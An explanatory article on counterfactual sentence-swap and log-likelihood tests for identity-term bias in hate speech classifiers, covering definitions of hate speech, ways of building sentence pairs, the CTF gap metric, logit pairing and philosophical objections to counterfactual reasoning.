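# Counterfactual log-likelihood tests for bias in hate speech classifiers

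## Hate speech classifiers, identity terms and sentence likelihood

A hate speech classifier is a program that gives a text a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or a score from which a label follows. Platforms and researchers use classifiers to sort more comments than human moderators could read. Words that name social groups, such as "Muslim" or "women", are called identity terms. Many classifiers react to the mere presence of these terms, and researchers have devised several tests for this. In a counterfactual log-likelihood test, the tester swaps the group named in a sentence for another and uses a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to text) to compute how probable each version is. Some researchers treat the difference as evidence of bias, while others use it to judge whether the two sentences are comparable.

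Most classifiers produce a score, then a label. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) gives mild examples from a detector whose scores run from 0 to 1. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. Replacing "very nice" with "very bad" raises the score to 0.3588, and replacing it with "shamelessly bad" raises it to 0.6120. At a threshold of 0.5, only the last version is flagged. Whoever runs the classifier picks the threshold and decides what happens to flagged text, which may be deleted, held temporarily or sent to a human moderator.

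### What counts as hate

International law has no universal definition of hate speech. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short test sentences, similarly defines hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Under that definition, "You make me sick" is not hateful, and neither is an insult to artists, because artists are not a protected group.

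Other developers use much broader definitions. The detector with the scores above counts hate, abuse and profanity together. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with a classifier for toxic comments, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The choice matters for any test that swaps groups. Suppose a tester replaces "women" with "artists" in an insult. Under the narrow definition the correct label changes. Under the broad one it stays the same, so a classifier that labels the two sentences differently is right by one standard and wrong by the other. (A pair whose two sentences may deserve different labels is asymmetric.)

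Of the 135 hate speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 23 report no definition of hate speech, 71 adopt an earlier one and 41 state their own. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), giving a model a dataset-specific definition instead of none changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of its predictions. For one model on one dataset, 19.1% of predictions changed but the overall score moved by only 0.7 points, because corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke existing definitions into 14 elements and tested definitions of differing detail on three language models. The choice of definition affected performance, but not in the same way for each model.

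Some apparent classifier errors reflect different definitions of hate speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current language models on HateCheck and found 26 sentences that all four got wrong. Of these, 24 abused an individual or an unprotected target, which the models labelled as hate speech but the benchmark did not.

### Three kinds of classifier

A fine-tuned encoder starts from a language model such as BERT, which converts a text into a list of numbers. Developers add a layer that turns this list into one raw score per label, then train the network on thousands of posts that people have labelled. The softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard discriminative design, in which the network learns the probability of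 a label given a text.

A verdict classifier can do without the labelled posts. The user gives a general-purpose language model an instruction and the text, and reads off the label. Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, obtained average accuracies between 55% and 67% on sexist and racist passages when the prompt held one worked example or none, and up to 85% with several. Those figures are now history. Wang and Song's four models, which they queried in September 2026 for a label, a confidence score and a written reason, all exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy on HateCheck. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences.)

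A class-conditional classifier chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Of the three designs, it is the only one that uses the probability of the text itself to reach a decision. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, explain the method with a film review, "A three-hour cinema master class". The usual approach compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as continuations of the review. Their alternative puts each verdict first and compares how probable the review is after it. Kasa and colleagues trained models that work this way, with one pass through the network per label. Their nine test datasets included one of hateful and offensive tweets.

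### How a group's name becomes evidence of hate

Dixon and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier, a convolutional network rather than a language model, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

In the held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same rate held throughout, a comment containing "gay" had about a 58% chance of being toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), six times the base rate. A network trained to predict the labels therefore learns to use the word as a predictor of toxicity. Because few harmless sentences contain the word, little in the data corrects this association. The imbalance varied by group. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "muslim" twice as common,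 while "atheist" and "feminist" showed no excess.

Dixon and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the data. They added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the over-represented terms, and retrained the network. Their measure of how far false-positive rates varied between identity terms fell from 74.13 to 52.94. In a control run with 4,620 randomly chosen passages it was 77.72, so the improvement came from balancing the terms rather than from adding data. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

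They used the term "unintended bias" for a model performing better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguished this from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a model scores comments containing the word "gay" too high, a site that deletes every comment above a threshold will silence people who write the word, while a site that uses the scores to order its review queue may publish their comments sooner than the rest.

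The same pattern appears outside Wikipedia. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain dataset that contained neutral words for minorities. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that classifiers trained on labelled posts often learn shortcuts that work in one dataset and fail in others.

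### Harmless mentions and missed attacks

A classifier can harm a group by flagging harmless sentences that mention it, which silences its members and anyone who writes about them. It can also fail to flag attacks on the group, which leaves the targets unprotected. Hartmann and colleagues call these over-moderation and under-moderation. A test for one can easily miss the other, as Röttger and colleagues' results show for four classifiers: two BERT models they fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja.

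| Share of HateCheck sentences labelled correctly (%) | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of a protected group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Identity templates, about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Identity templates, about disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
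| Identity templates, about Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |

SiftNinja made no mistakes on neutral mentions because it labelled almost everything non-hateful. The last three rows use the same sentences with only the group changed, and roughly three quarters of those sentences are hateful. The BERT model with the smaller training set did badly on sentences about women, while the other BERT model did worst on sentences about disabled people. Since the two models share an architecture, the most likely cause of the difference is their training data, though Röttger and colleagues caution that such tests give only indirect evidence about causes.

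Reliance on identity terms may contribute to both harms. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services relied heavily on these terms and did poorly on attacks that contained none. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely implicit, machine-written hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

When Wang and Song (2026) compared identical sentences about different groups, the differences in false alarms mostly disappeared. However, two of the four models still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' written reasons link this gap to how hate speech is defined. In 22 of the 30 sentence templates where one model missed the attack on women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet cited protected-group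 status when the same words were about another group. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

### Tokens, log-likelihoods and logits

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model such as GPT-2 computes, at each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the tokens that came before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the sentence. These products soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, write the log-likelihood of a sentence x with tokens x₀, x₁ and so on as

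log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Take "She is Muslim" and "She is Catholic", with each word as one token. All the numbers here are illustrative. Let the model assign 0.05 to "She", 0.2 to "is" after "She", and then 0.001 to "Muslim" and 0.002 to "Catholic". In natural logarithms:

- "She is Muslim": −3.0 − 1.6 − 6.9 = −11.5
- "She is Catholic": −3.0 − 1.6 − 6.2 = −10.8

The log-likelihood difference is 0.7 in favour of "Catholic", which means that the model finds that sentence twice as probable.

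A logit is a classifier's score before conversion into a probability. With two classes, it equals the logarithm of the odds. If a classifier gives "She is Muslim" a probability of 0.2 of being hateful, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and the logit is log 0.25 = −1.4. A probability of one half gives a logit of zero. The same change in probability changes the logit more near 0 or 1 than near one half. Moving from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.7 to the logit, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. Studies that report a counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap, the average difference in a classifier's output across swapped sentences, therefore need to state whether they use logits or probabilities.

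### Three uses of likelihood

Likelihood can be used to measure a language model's associations, in which case the 0.7 is itself a finding about the language model. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) classes such scores as probability-based metrics, alongside metrics that use a model's internal vectors and metrics that use the text it generates. One pair proves little, since "Catholic" may just be more common in the training text. A consistent preference for one group in sentences about crime, for example, would be stronger evidence.

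Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues want a classifier to give similar outputs when one group replaces another in a sentence, but only if the swap preserves the sentence's meaning and label. For example, an insult telling Mexicans to go back to their countries is still hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but it no longer makes the same sense with "women". They use likelihood as a filter, keeping a swapped sentence only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. With the numbers above, the swap from "Muslim" to "Catholic" passes and the reverse swap fails. They deliberately chose a language model with known stereotypes, which would count as a defect when measuring associations, because the stereotypes help identify sentences that depend on a particular group.

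A class-conditional classifier labels a text by comparing its likelihood under "hateful" with its likelihood under "not hateful". Swapping one identity term for another doesn't change the decision if it lowers both likelihoods by the same factor.

A tester has to run a classifier on both sentences to find out how it handles them, because their likelihoods under a language model don't determine the classifier's decisions. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 supplies the likelihoods and a fine-tuned BERT, a separate network with separate training, does the classifying. GPT-2 could give "She is Catholic" a log-likelihood 0.7 higher than the other sentence while BERT gives both a logit of −1.4. Two equally probable sentences could also receive very different logits. A verdict classifier might supply both the likelihood and the classification score from a single network,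 but its verdict depends on the probability of the label after the text, which can stay the same when the probability of the text changes.

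## How counterfactual sentence pairs are built

Testing a classifier for fairness requires pairs of sentences that the classifier should treat alike. The sentences in a usable pair differ only in the group they mention and any words that depend on it, and both are grammatical and deserve the same label. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Christians go to church", whose counterpart is "Jews go to temple". If the tester replaced only "Christians", the classifier might react to an odd sentence rather than to the group.

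Testers build pairs in four main ways. The table shows what each might produce from the invented sentence "Christians in my town walk to church every Sunday."

| Method | Possible result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "Jews in my town walk to their place of worship." | The wording has to suit every group, so it is bland |
| Word-list substitution | "Women in my town walk to church every Sunday." | A gender replaces a religion |
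| Substitution within one category | "Jews in my town walk to church every Sunday." | "Church" and "Sunday" no longer fit |
| Rewriting by a language model | "Jews in my town walk to temple every Saturday." | Three words differ instead of one |

### Templates and word lists

A template is a sentence with a gap, which the tester fills with one identity term after another. The words around the gap determine whether the sentence is hateful, so whoever writes the template also sets the label. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, translated short phrases such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]" into Dutch. Their 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic templates, each filled with 85 terms, gave 2,890 sentences. HateCheck's identity templates work the same way, and Wang and Song count 421 that have versions for all seven of its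 protected groups. Because templates can be hateful or harmless, they can test for both missed attacks and false alarms. But people rarely write like this online, so a classifier may handle templates well and real posts badly.

Word-list substitution starts from real posts. Garg and colleagues took a list of 50 identity terms and, for every pair of terms, replaced each occurrence of one with the other. This takes little effort and yields many pairs, but it ignores context. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, found that such substitution had turned "white house" into "black house" and made a comment describe Obama as white. Garg and colleagues measured substitution effects only on comments of at most ten tokens, where a swap is more likely to make sense.

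The list also determines which groups the test covers. Bauer and colleagues had to adapt an English list for Dutch. They added "Moroccan", which names a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out "Sikhs", who rarely appear in Dutch hate speech.

A tester can avoid some bad swaps by staying within one social category, such as replacing a religion only with another religion. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared this strategy with others, and their data give it some support. In posts where GPT-2 ranked the original term second among all candidates, the top-ranked term came from the same category 86% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sorted their dictionary by word class as well, so that "woman" could become "man" but not an adjective. This prevented many grammatical errors, but "speak Dutch" still became "speak Latina".

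Swapping one group for another in the same category can still change a sentence's label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, give the example of a post that calls a Muslim a terrorist because of his religion. "Muslim" and "Jew" both name religious groups, but the stereotype is associated only with Muslims, so the swap changes what the post conveys.

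### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change several words at once and repair the grammar. Bauer and colleagues tried two instructions, one with their term list and one without. With the list, the model followed it too literally. It turned a phrase about coming out as a woman into "coming out as old", and it changed the colour in a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black". Without the list, the model chose more sensible replacements and even exchanged typically Dutch names for Arabic-sounding ones, but it sometimes strayed far from the original, in one case replacing a football club's colours with terms about education.

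Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) studied this approach in most detail in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. Their task differs slightly from a swap. The rewritten comment must remove every reference to a chosen group while keeping the original's label and, as far as possible, its meaning. The replacement may be another group or something neutral. For example, "Some people are born transgender" became "Some people are born left-handed".

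LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, rewrote the comments. Each prompt contained seven examples of other kinds of rewriting, such as making a sentence scarier or more flowery, followed by the comment and an instruction like "make this not about Muslims". Examples closer to the task worked worse, because the model copied their content. When the last two examples mentioned beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand, weightlifters turned up 31 times in its rewrites of 100 unrelated comments.

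LaMDA produced up to 16 versions of each comment. Three automatic filters then removed the poor ones:

- BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with the original
- BERTScore, which uses BERT to measure similarity in meaning
- a small classifier that predicts whether the text still refers to the group

Each filter had a cut-off of 0.5. Of the versions that passed, the one with the highest average of the two similarity scores went to human raters. They judged whether it was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group openly or by implication ("bathroom bill" implies transgender people), and whether it deserved the same label. They also rated how close it stayed to the original on a scale from 0 to 4.

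The scale allows quite large changes. In a question about opening a meeting with a Muslim prayer to Allah, replacing the prayer with "a prayer" scores 4, "a Christian prayer to God" scores 3 and "a brief political statement" scores 2. Fryer and colleagues counted a pair as good if it met the first three criteria and scored at least 2.

They compared LaMDA with three alternatives on 200 comments about Islam that at most one annotator in ten had considered toxic. One alternative deleted words on a list, another replaced them with Christian counterparts, such as "mosque" with "church", and the third was Polyjuice, a general-purpose tool that uses GPT-2 to produce variations on a sentence. Three members of the team rated the texts without knowing which method had produced them.

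| Method | Fluent (%) | No reference to Islam (%) | Same label (%) | Good pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Substitution | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

The word list clearly outperformed rewriting, the alternative that the paper proposes, partly because Islam suits substitution unusually well. The list paired nearly every Muslim term with a hand-picked Christian one, so secondary references changed consistently too. The advantage disappeared on three other topics, as the next table shows. Writers seldom name majority groups, so "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind, whereas a rewrite can use "athletes".

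LaMDA struggled most to remove the reference altogether, and the automatic ranking made this worse. Across the four topics, 200 of its top-ranked rewrites failed, but for 105 of those, one rater found a plausible version lower in the ranking. Counting these would have raised the success rate to 75%. LaMDA dates from 2022, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Fryer and colleagues then ran Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on the good pairs. Perspective gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the score fell when the sentence no longer mentioned the group.

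| Topic of the original | Good pairs, LaMDA (%) | Good pairs, substitution (%) | Average score change, LaMDA | Average score change, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 48.5 | 50.0 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Transgender people | 36.4 | 35.0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Judaism | 50.5 | 50.0 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Islam | 58.5 | 80.0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Every average is negative, although people had rated the originals as harmless. Mentioning each group apparently raised Perspective's toxicity score. For the two religions, replacing the group with Christians lowered the score much less than LaMDA's more varied rewrites did. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier scores all talk of religion as similarly toxic. If so, a test that only swaps one religion for another will miss most of the problem.

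The substitution averages come from only 7 to 16 pairs per topic, so this remains a conjecture. LaMDA's rewrites also changed more of the text, which might have lowered the scores. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the larger comparison on Islam, deletion lowered the score by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.15 for LaMDA and 0.08 for substitution, even though the good deletion pairs differed from their originals only in the missing words.

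### Symmetric and asymmetric pairs

The condition that both sentences deserve the same label is the hardest to check, because no grammar tool or word list can settle it. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult online and hardly ever the second, so the pair is asymmetric and different scores may be correct. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" form a symmetric pair, because both are harmless statements and deserve the same label.

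Treating an asymmetric pair as symmetric requires the classifier to give both sentences the same output, so it must either flag the harmless sentence or miss the insult. Missing the insult hurts the group that the test was supposed to protect. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that their baseline had caught but a classifier trained to ignore identity terms had missed. In 27 of them, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named.

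Garg and colleagues require equal outputs only when the original comment is non-toxic, as a rule of thumb for avoiding swaps that change the correct label. If a comment is toxic because it applies a stereotype to one group, most swapped versions deserve a different label because the stereotype doesn't fit most other groups. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, but Garg and colleagues note that one mentioning "black power" may well become toxic when the swap turns the phrase into "white power".

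A larger drawback of the rule is that if a tester looks only at harmless originals, a classifier can catch an insult to one group, miss the same insult to another, and still pass. The test would not reveal the missed attacks on women that Wang and Song found. Fryer and colleagues accepted a similar limitation when they restricted their data to non-toxic comments, because many toxic comments are toxic only through a slur, and removing the slur leaves nothing offensive. Hateful templates avoid this problem because their writers can choose insults that work equally well against any group.

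When used for training, the rule failed to separate the two kinds of pair. Garg and colleagues penalised unequal outputs only on non-toxic comments, but the resulting classifier also treated both sentences in toxic pairs alike, including in the asymmetric ones.

Some swaps produce more asymmetric pairs than others. Dorner and colleagues showed crowd workers 720 pairs of comments that swapped men with women, Christians with Muslims, or black with white people. A third of the pairs came from word replacement, a third from GPT-3, and a third from a pair of networks that masked the words signalling one group and filled the gaps with words for another. They asked the workers whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. For each method, the majority said yes for at least 93% of pairs.

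In a random sample of 500 pairs from a larger pool, the share fell to 78.8%. This pool also contained swaps across categories, which probably explains much of the drop. One such swap changed a question beginning "You boys don't go fishing" to "You Hindus don't go fishing", which reads as mockery. Other pairs failed because GPT-3 wrote something unrelated to the original.

### The closest possible world

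The logic of these tests comes from a philosophical account of "what if" statements that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in 1968 and 1973. On this account, the claim "if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is true if the window stays intact in the closest possible worlds where she doesn't throw it, meaning those most similar to ours. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues apply this idea to text. They treat the original post as the actual world, and their likelihood filter is meant to keep only the swaps that yield a "closest possible world".

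Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that similarity between worlds is vague. Their example is the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This sounds true, but a world in which the button fails is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so by the standard of similarity the claim is false. Sentence pairs raise the same problem. "Jews go to church" is closer to "Christians go to church" in wording, but "Jews go to temple" is closer in meaning, so the tester has to decide which kind of similarity matters.

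A further objection to the swap is that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else about them as it was. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that centuries of slavery, segregation and law created racial categories, and that these categories affect how people interpret everything else about a person. She therefore rejects the common view that discrimination is whatever changes when race changes and everything else stays fixed.

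Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by going through the main theories of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to swap. If history and power constitute races, a modeller can't change race while holding those fixed. A modeller could change race in isolation only if it were a biological trait, a theory Kasirzadeh and Smart regard as scientifically outdated. They don't rule out counterfactuals, but they ask developers to state what they think a social category is and to justify their standard of similarity.

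Some researchers answer that they vary only the perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research. Kasirzadeh and Smart are not persuaded, because people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive race.

Garg and colleagues, citing Kohler-Hausmann, give a simpler reply: they manipulate words in a text, not people's identities. This describes the procedure accurately. Replacing "gay" with "straight" is a well-defined operation, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a person who differs only in sexual orientation.

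Kohler-Hausmann's argument, however, also applies when only words change. In a well-known kind of experiment, researchers send employers identical résumés under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. The name can change how an employer reads the rest of the résumé. A high school diploma may count for less under the second name, because segregation and neglect left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Kohler-Hausmann still regards such experiments as valuable evidence of discrimination. She thinks they are persuasive because people share the moral judgement that the two applicants ought to be treated alike, not because the experiments isolate race.

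The same holds for sentence pairs. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ by one word, but only the first is an insult, because of how people have used the word. The reply shows that the tester can make the swap, but not whether the two sentences deserve the same label, and whether a difference in the classifier's output is unfair depends on that. With symmetric pairs this problem goes unnoticed because nearly everyone agrees on the answer. With asymmetric pairs, somebody who knows how people talk about the groups has to judge each case. Garg and colleagues say that deciding which pairs should receive equal predictions raises difficult ethical and philosophical questions.

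Such judgements are hard to automate. Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 5,490 pairs that crowd workers had judged. In its most balanced setting, it recognised 46.6% of the pairs that did not call for equal treatment and wrongly rejected 13.2% of those that did. The workers' answers were also noisy. The team asked two more workers about each of 500 doubtful pairs that one worker and the classifier had both labelled as calling for equal treatment. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three workers judged that equal treatment was not called for.

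## Tests that compare the classifier's outputs

A classifier-output test runs the classifier on both sentences of a counterfactual pair and compares the two scores or labels. If the sentences should get the same label, a large difference means the classifier's decision depends on which group the sentence names.

### The CTF gap

Garg and colleagues introduced the measure that several later papers adopted, the counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap. For a sentence x, its swapped versions x′ and a classifier that gives each sentence a score f between 0 and 1,

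CTF gap(x) = average over all x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The gap for a whole dataset is the average over all sentences that have at least one swapped version.

A baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. If the list of terms contains only "gay" and "straight", the gap is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The classifier scored the same sentence 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". If the list contains all five terms, the gap for the "gay" sentence is the average of 0.96, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, which is 0.78. The gap for the "straight" sentence is 0.42. The result for a dataset therefore depends on the list of terms and on which groups the original sentences mention.

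The formula uses absolute differences, so the gap would be the same if the classifier called the "straight" sentence toxic and the "gay" sentence harmless. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers and fitted 22 fairness metrics into a common scheme. They note that a signed measure quickly shows the direction of a bias. They also recommend reporting results for each group, because an average dilutes a problem that affects only a few groups. For example, the Dutch classifier that Bauer and colleagues used as their baseline had an overall gap of 0.36 on non-toxic templates, but the gap ranged from 0.03 for terms about age to 0.46 for terms about ideology.

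### Probabilities, logits and labels

Later papers kept the name "CTF gap" but calculated it from different quantities. The table shows three versions calculated from Garg and colleagues' baseline scores, using a threshold of 0.5 to convert scores to labels.

| Pair | Scores | Gap in probabilities | Gap in logits | Gap in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay / straight | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.96 | 7.8 | 1 |
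| Muslim / Jewish | 0.46, 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Christian / straight | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

The gap between "Muslim" and "Jewish" is nine times the gap between "Christian" and "straight" when measured in probabilities, but the two gaps are almost equal in logits. The labels are the same within each pair. Czarnowska and colleagues advise using at least one metric based on probabilities and one based on labels, since labels show which differences affect decisions and probabilities show differences too small to change a label.

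Garg and colleagues average differences in probability. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use logits, and their formula sums the differences. A sum would grow with every additional pair, so the values they report, between 0.42 and 2.24, are presumably averages. Bauer and colleagues copy that formula but apply it to labels. Again assuming an average, their 0.36 would mean that the label differed in 36% of comparisons.

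Three papers report baseline gaps of 0.140, 1.99 and 0.36. The classifier with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the fairest, partly because the papers use different sentences and their lists contain 50, 77 and 85 terms.

Czarnowska and colleagues point out that Dixon and colleagues' measure of how false-positive rates vary also adds up the differences for all terms. A longer list of terms would therefore raise the total even if the classifier stayed the same.

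### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured the gaps on a private collection from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They trained each version of the classifier ten times and averaged the results. They used 35 of the 50 identity terms in training and held out the other 15 to see whether a remedy would also help groups it had not covered.

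The baseline had a gap of 0.140 on non-toxic comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. The higher figure is harder to interpret, because toxic comments produce more asymmetric pairs, in which a difference may be correct. The team then compared three remedies:

- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.
- Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the original's label.
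- Logit pairing keeps the comments as they are and penalises the network for giving the two sentences of a pair different logits.

With logit pairing, the network learns by minimising

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ average over x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary penalty for a score that disagrees with the label y, g is the logit, and λ sets the weight given to equality. To save computation, the team drew one random swapped version of each comment instead of averaging over all its swapped versions.

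The "gay" and "straight" sentences show the effect of λ. Their logits are 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary penalty for scoring the harmless "gay" sentence at 0.98 is 3.9 (the negative logarithm of 0.02). Multiplying the difference in logits by λ gives the added penalty for unequal treatment, which is 0.39 when λ = 0.05 and 39 when λ = 5. At the higher value, the added penalty is ten times the ordinary one, so making the two outputs equal reduces the total far more than getting the label right.

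| Training method | Gap, non-toxic comments, training terms | Gap, non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Gap, toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Logit pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

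Strong logit pairing cut the gap on non-toxic comments by 99% for the training terms but by 16% for the held-out terms. Blindness barely reduced the gap for the held-out terms. A developer who relies on either method has to list every group that matters, because the classifier may treat a group missing from the list much as it did before.

Pairing only non-toxic comments also equalised the classifier's outputs on toxic ones. Garg and colleagues traced this to the vectors the network uses to represent words. In the baseline, the average cosine similarity between two identity terms was 0.25, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. After strong pairing on non-toxic comments, it was 0.81. The training had made the terms nearly interchangeable, and the network uses the same vectors for toxic and non-toxic comments.

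### A small gap can hide bad decisions

A classifier can give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. The blind classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.61, and the score was the same with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim" in place of "gay". At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all four harmless sentences, while the baseline would flag only one. With strong logit pairing, the four sentences scored 0.13 or 0.14, so none would be flagged.

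For every method Garg and colleagues tested, the probability that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one was between 0.962 and 0.964, so the remedies seemed to have little effect on the main task. But most comments contain no identity term. Among those that do, the classifiers with smaller gaps recognised more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

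The team examined the 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught but the classifier trained with logit pairing (λ = 5) missed. Of these, 27, or about a third, had asymmetric counterparts. The other 56 were toxic for reasons that did not depend on the group. The baseline had probably used the group's name as extra evidence in these cases, and without it the insult alone did not raise the score above the threshold. The classifier trained with logit pairing also caught 20 toxic comments that the baseline had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart.

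In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College found that logit pairing reduced classification performance much more than in the original study. They trained similar networks and evaluated them on Civil Comments, a public collection of forum comments. The general trends matched, but strong logit pairing reached a near-zero gap by calling most comments non-toxic. The students suspect that the difference between the Wikipedia comments and the forum comments made the drop in performance larger. A classifier that gives every comment the same score has a gap of exactly zero, so a gap means little unless the researchers also report how many toxic comments the classifier catches.

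A prompt can reduce a language model's gap even more directly, by instructing the model to give similar scores. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) fill the blank in a template with different groups and compute the variance of a model's toxicity scores. When a risk measure based on this variance exceeds a threshold, they send a second prompt that instructs the model to keep the scores of sentences that differ only in the group within 0.02 of one another. In their example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. To avoid identical values, the prompt prescribes offsets of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, in the order in which the sentences appear. Because the model can lower the variance by following the instruction to keep scores close, the lower variance doesn't show that it would treat the groups alike if it saw each comment separately.

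### HateCheck's validated templates

A test needs sentences with known labels, or it may reward a classifier for being consistently wrong. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to provide such sentences. They derived its 29 tests from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover different kinds of hateful sentence, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For instance, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

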